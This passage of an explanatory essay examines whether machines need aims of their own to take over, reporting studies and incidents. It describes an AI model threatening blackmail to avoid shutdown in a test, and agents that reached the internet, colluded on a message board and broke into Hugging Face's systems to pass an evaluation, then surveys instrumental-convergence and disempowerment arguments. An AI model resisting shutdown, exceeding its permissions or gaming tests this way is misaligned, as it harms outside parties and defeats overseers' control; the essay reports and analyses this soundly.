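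One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text after a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with passages about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and described AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations.

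The researchers then put each model in the role of an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, the assistant had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the dilemmas, and the researchers deliberately left out the rest. The table gives the share of bad choices.

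| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would produce the bad action half the time, so the ordinary version was not far from guessing. Bad choices became clearly less common when the filter removed text about AI, so something in that text had made them more likely. The extra stories about bad AI had surprisingly little effect, raising the rate of bad choices by six points on situations they covered and not at all on the others. Good examples had a much larger effect, perhaps because many of them showed an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, and a model that has never read about such choices has no examples to follow.

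All four versions then got the same training in following instructions and answering safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with good examples. But the version with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. However, some ways of adding the bad examples near the end of the initial training caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

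So the theory that villains in the training text make a villainous model needs qualification. The models were also small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a plan. In a further test, the good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for the behaviour of a much larger model. In 2025, its researchers tested Claude Opus 4 as an assistant in a fictional company, with access to simulated emails. Bölling's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that in 96% of tests, the model threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

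Anthropic's evidence includes its attempts to correct the problem. It found that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail but did not improve the model's results on a separate assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (the principles Anthropic wrote for it) and stories about AI systems behaving admirably helped more widely, although this material looked nothing like the tests.

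But good stories could improve a model even if bad ones hadn't caused its bad behavior, just as people can learn manners from a book without having learned rudeness from one. The model's aim of staying switched on may also have come from its work, since an assistant that has been shut down can't finish anything. Blackmail in a fictional office fits both explanations. An experiment like Tice and colleagues' on a model of Claude's size could help distinguish them, but it would be very expensive. Anthropic is also unsure whether later training gives models goals of their own, besides refining the character they play.

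If Anthropic is right, the content reading holds in this case but the aims reading fails. The machine's aim did come from people, but they were novelists and bloggers, and many of them presumably wrote about it as a warning.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into real computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack the company.

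OpenAI had assigned the agents ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The instructions made clear that no other route counted. The agents had no permission to use the internet, and OpenAI meant them to work separately.

Many of the test's tasks had no solution, by mistake. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks began to look for other ways to pass. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another on an improvised message board. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there were among the unsolved 198.

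METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

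Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, but METR concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluator worked. According to OpenAI, most agents had already worked out the right answer by a forbidden method. But they had read the published description of the test and inferred that the evaluator would also check their method, so they looked to Hugging Face for clues about how to make the answer seem legitimate.

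OpenAI's version of the evaluator did not run this check. The agents could have submitted the answer days earlier and passed, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. METR used these records to classify the motives of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour, and found that most had several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
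|---|---|
| Information about the evaluator, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access to computers or accounts that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR classed the evaluator as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. These numbers are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting and METR's staff had no time to check it carefully. They also could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had described the attack misleadingly. OpenAI's account still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver. In both accounts, though, the attack was a means of passing the test.

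It is harder to explain why the agents went so far. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so the best available explanation comes from OpenAI, which has the data but also a reputation to protect. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to probe hidden files and system settings, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI had trained some models to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised messages began when agents carried this habit into tasks they were supposed to do alone.

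Agents also adopted one another's aims. One wrote that it should not harm outside systems without authorisation, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first carried on as if someone with authority had given permission. Others gave up their own chances of succeeding to help the group. METR describes an agent that wanted to keep its remaining budget but apparently agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, because other agents argued that the result would help hundreds.

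The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, so ignorance doesn't explain much of their behavior. A few refused to take part, but in METR's records, no agent tried to alert a human.

### Does "originated" fit any of these aims?

The cases have different sources, and several are uncertain.

| Case | What the system tended towards | Likely source |
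|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Hitting the same targets | Given, through a badly chosen score |
| CoinRun | The right-hand end | Learned by accident |
| Insecure code | No single result | Learned by accident, perhaps from characters in the training text |
| Blackmail test | Staying switched on | Copied, according to Anthropic, but possibly derived |
| Hugging Face | Passing the test | Given |
| Hugging Face | Finding out about the evaluator | Derived |
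| Hugging Face | Helping the group | Copied from other agents, or extended from team training |

A defender of the aims reading could say that the attack derived from what the programmers wanted, as Samuel said of a machine's "subsidiary intentions". OpenAI wanted its agents to do well on the test. But it also told them to use only the specified weakness, and they ignored that instruction, so their aim derived from only part of what OpenAI wanted.

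If originating means producing something that the system's builders neither specified nor knew about, several of these aims technically qualify. But the CoinRun agents seem to deserve little credit, since they ran right because of where people had put the coins. The same definition would also cover an unintended smudge that a photocopier leaves on every page, if its builders didn't know about it.

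The word fits the Hugging Face agents better, but mainly for their plans. They divided up the work, recruited volunteers and built tools for a project that nobody at OpenAI had thought of. The project's purpose was still to pass a test OpenAI had given them. The agents that sacrificed their own tasks come closest to having a new aim, because they stopped trying to pass and worked for others instead. But they did not invent the idea of helping a team, which OpenAI had trained into some of its models.

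These agents' aims depended on more than the model's weights. Agents running on the same model read the same board, and most joined the attack while a few refused. OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Developers who want to know what a model will pursue therefore have to test it under the conditions where it will work, including alongside other agents.

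## Must a machine have aims of its own to take over?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. They did serious damage in pursuit of an aim that was not originally theirs, which is awkward for an old argument that machines can't take over:

1. Machines originate nothing.
2. So they have no aims of their own.
3. So they can't take over.

Recent machine discoveries already cast doubt on the first claim. Even someone who accepts the first two claims can reject the third, because water hyacinth can take over a lake without wanting anything. A defender of the third claim could answer that people know how to clear a lake, and that a takeover they couldn't reverse would probably require planning against them. Planning does require an aim, but the aim can come from someone else, as it does for a hired burglar, who plans as carefully as one working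 for himself.

### Getting what you asked for

Wiener discussed the danger again in February 1964, a few weeks before he died. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked him whether talk of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction. He said it was, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike", his nickname for the machine.

He had no doubt that people were already considering using learning machines to decide whether to start a nuclear war. He repeated his 1960 warning that such a machine, given the wrong criterion for winning, may "win the war technically and destroy everything". He wanted people to use machines instead to find out what would happen if they pressed the button in different circumstances and, above all, when not to press it.

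The generals, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, get what they asked for. This is a disaster but not yet a takeover, because although people may be too late to correct the machine, it has no reason to stop them.

### Why almost any goal might lead to a struggle for control

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal would give a sufficiently intelligent machine such a reason. Bostrom listed things that help with many goals, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better and having more resources. He called this instrumental convergence, because machines with different final goals would converge on the same means.

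Suppose a machine has a year to calculate as many digits of π as possible. Its computer produces 1 trillion digits a month, so if it starts immediately it will have 12 trillion by the end of the year. If it instead spends the first two months obtaining nine more computers, the ten together will produce 100 trillion digits in the remaining ten months. But if somebody switched them all off six months into the year, it would have only 40 trillion, so it also has a reason to prevent that.

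A machine built to translate novels or design bridges could do more of that work with more computers and electricity. People own the computers and control the electricity, so a machine that seeks more of either may come into conflict with them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than us would plausibly have incentives to seek power over us if their objectives were problematic.

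Whether the machine should act on the incentive depends on the risk. Suppose it would have to steal the computers, and that if the theft failed, its owner would switch it off before it had calculated anything. Stealing is then the better plan only if its chance of success is above 12%, since 12% of 100 trillion is 12 trillion. A machine that also cared about obeying the law might not steal however likely it was to succeed.

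Whether gathering resources would help a machine also depends on its goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would delay the milk.

But a limited goal does not always limit what a machine does. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* describes a version of Bostrom's best-known example in which a powerful AI has to make exactly one million paper clips. Once it has made them, it can never be completely certain of its count. If it has no other goal, it always has a reason to build more equipment and check again, however small the gain in certainty. A designer could prevent this by making the machine take into account the resources that checking uses, but would have to foresee the problem first.

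### How much the argument proves

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. So the argument has to show that a machine would probably seek power, not just that power would be useful to it.

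To test this, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He treats them as a random draw from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks what she would choose if perfectly rational. In any one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. In a choice among three, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each option, so no option's chance can exceed 50%. Under a slightly stronger assumption, she is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations, the chances for the three options are 38%, 33% and 29%.

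The results are different when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia can take prize A today, or wait and take B, C, D or E on a later day. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 80% chance that she will wait. She is therefore biased towards choices that leave her more options later.

She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose A or B, or change them and certainly end up with A. She may also care whether her desires change, so there are three possible outcomes. If each is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

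Gallow thinks these biases give Bostrom only weak support. A bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. If the safe option ends the game and surviving Russian roulette leads to further choices, a Sia that plans the whole game in advance is much more likely to start with Russian roulette. An option can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that it doesn't show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

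One reply is that Gallow's results about one-off choices don't address the worry about machines seeking resources, because people who have that worry expect the machines to use the resources later. Money and computers are useful largely because they keep options open, as waiting does in the prize example. His model doesn't show how often real decisions have this structure, but long projects often do.

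A more serious problem is that nobody draws a machine's desires at random. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but says that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do it. This could make the machine safer if the task is to fetch milk. But companies also want machines to work for weeks on difficult, open-ended projects, where extra resources are nearly always useful. The Hugging Face agents sought access to other people's computers in order to pass a test, so at least some trained systems already derive this kind of subgoal.

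Other philosophers question particular parts of the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts are adequate. For example, it is unclear whether an act promotes a goal whenever it makes success slightly more likely.

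Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that machines may want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying its rivals. This is a good reason not to infer extinction from a desire for power, but it is less reassuring about takeover, since a state can conquer its neighbours and leave most of their inhabitants alive.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

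In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans evolved as primates that were often violent, and intelligence helped individuals dominate others. In their view, though, intelligence does not produce the drive to dominate, "any more than horns do". Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Artificial systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun conclude that the intelligence of such systems can serve whatever goals we set.

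Intelligence alone probably doesn't produce such a drive, but the machine that calculates π doesn't need one. It only has to work out that it can't calculate while switched off.

Zador and LeCun would presumably answer that the machine should be given better goals. They mention Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. But engineers would have to turn that law into a score or a set of examples, with the same risk of unintended aims as in the boat race and CoinRun.

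The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar objection. In a passage that Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reproduces, he says that stories of machine takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He sees intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal that comes from elsewhere.

Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Pinker infers that a clever machine need not want to rule us, while Bostrom infers that it need not want anything we would approve of. Both inferences are correct, but only Bostrom's covers a machine that seeks control as a means to something else. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker treats both intentional and accidental subjugation as dubious scenarios, but his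 remark about alpha males is an argument only against the intentional kind.

### Machines that never refuse an order

Zador and LeCun concede that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but they write that the robots "will remain under our command, and we will have only ourselves to blame". Even if they are right, the robots could still endanger people who don't control them.

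In the same 1964 issue of U.S. News & World Report, Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the computer to a knife. An irresponsible person can make a weapon of either, he said, but nobody would ban knives for that reason. The comparison fails when machines can replace other people. Anyone who wants to rule a country has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and having a knife doesn't remove that need.

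*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes governments' need for people as a check on their power. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse an order, overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would weaken these checks. Suppose a president who has lost an election needs ten army units to stay in power, and each has an 80% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If obedient machines replace them, it is close to 100%.

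The machines' lack of a will makes this more dangerous. The president wants them because they have no ambitions and no conscience. A developer could train them to refuse unlawful orders, but they would then need a standard other than the wishes of the person in charge, and people would have to trust that standard.

In this case the president has taken over, not the machines, and he might still depend on the engineers who maintain them. But everyone else could lose control of their affairs just as permanently.

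### Handing over decisions

People can also give up control without anyone seizing it. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely that danger and called it "essentially intellectual laziness". He complained about people who worship gadgets and people who leave decisions to machines out of laziness or cowardice. He said that if people ended up less smart than their machines, "that will be suicide" and not assassination. He guessed that people used computers intelligently in only 10% of cases, and thought they often used them as a substitute for intelligence they didn't have.

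Wiener blamed people's character, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen through individually reasonable decisions. Suppose two shipping companies use equally good software to negotiate contracts. At one company, employees spend a day checking each contract. The other lets the software sign within a minute and wins most of the business, so the first company stops checking too. Ten years later, neither employs anyone who could negotiate a contract, even though the software has always done exactly what its owners wanted.

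Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because economies and governments need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people will lose much of the income that lets them influence what companies produce. Governments that depend on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that rely on oil revenue and need taxpayers less.

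People could become richer while this happens. If their total income doubles while the economy grows tenfold, their share of it falls to a fifth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford basic necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would protect people's spending but make them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People can keep losing control in these ways without a deliberate power grab by AI, even if every system follows the goal its owner set. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and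 not the work of any single agent.

This argument is plausible but hard to test, because no society has ever done without human labour. The comparison with oil states also offers some hope. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so people who already have political power may be able to keep it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that technical progress in AI will continue uninterrupted. If progress stops when machines can do half of all jobs, employers and governments will still need people for the other half.

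Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the handover to be slow. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that power is what matters. They also argue that people adopt AI slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. They had examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. They call the paper-clip scenario speculative because it rests on assumptions that research has yet to confirm or refute.

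AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues in reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and thinks AI companies in particular have little to slow them down.

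These figures show that people started using AI quickly, but not that they gave it control. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion can ignore the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. To measure a handover of control, researchers would have to find out how often people overrule the machine and whether they still could. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice the problem, but it would not remove the competition that makes companies stop checking.

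Distinguishing intelligence from power is useful but not entirely reassuring, because a moderately intelligent program can have a great deal of power if people authorize it to sign contracts.

### A devil in Silicon Valley's image

The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks fears of AI reflect business more than machines. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he starts from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that becomes so effective at its task that it destroys civilisation and covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this believable because they know companies that behave this way, eliminating competitors and ignoring the consequences. He gives the example of Uber, which persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings as drivers.

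Chiang argues that the strawberry machine lacks insight. It is supposedly clever enough to solve problems no human could, yet it never evaluates whether its plan is a good idea, which most adults can do. Companies lack insight too, he says, because capitalism discourages the people in charge from using theirs. He thinks the technologists have created "a devil in their own image", though they are probably sincere.

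The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and future AIs may both pursue a single goal and ignore everything else people value. But he argued that this resemblance doesn't show such AIs are imaginary, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars doesn't prove that nobody will build a fusion plant. He also noted that the modern argument came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later. The fear dates back at least to Butler's letter of 1863, long before Silicon Valley existed.

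Alexander's reply doesn't answer Chiang's point about insight, but a reader did in the comments. A machine may understand that people didn't want strawberry fields everywhere and not care, just as people who know that evolution "designed" them to have children may still use contraception. The Hugging Face agents often wrote that their attack was outside their task, and most of them continued anyway.

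Chiang's comparison with companies is most useful as an argument about the gradual handover of control. If a company can pursue profit without anyone in it asking whether the results are good, a system can act against people's interests without having a will of its own. Companies still need employees, who can object or resign, and customers with money. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when companies no longer need either.

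### Which fears need a will

Popular fears of a machine takeover mix several kinds of story. In this section, having a will means wanting something for its own sake, not just working towards a goal that somebody set or that training produced.

| Fear | Does it need a will? | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine wakes up and wants to rule | Yes | A desire for power itself |
| A machine hates people or wants revenge | Yes | Something like human emotions |
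| A machine resists being switched off | No | A task it can't finish when it is off |
| A machine destroys people while doing its job | No | A badly stated goal and enough power |
| A machine army keeps a dictator in office | No | Obedience |
| People gradually lose their say | No | Competition and convenience |

The best-known films combine these fears. In *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Without the self-awareness, it is much like the war computer that Wiener described in 1964. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL kills members of the spaceship's crew to avoid being disconnected. This looks like a will to live, but a machine whose only goal was to complete the mission could do the same, because it would have to stay connected to complete it.

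A proof that machines can never have a will would therefore rule out the first two fears in the table but leave the other four. It might even make the dictator more dangerous, because he could be sure that his army would never develop aims of its own.
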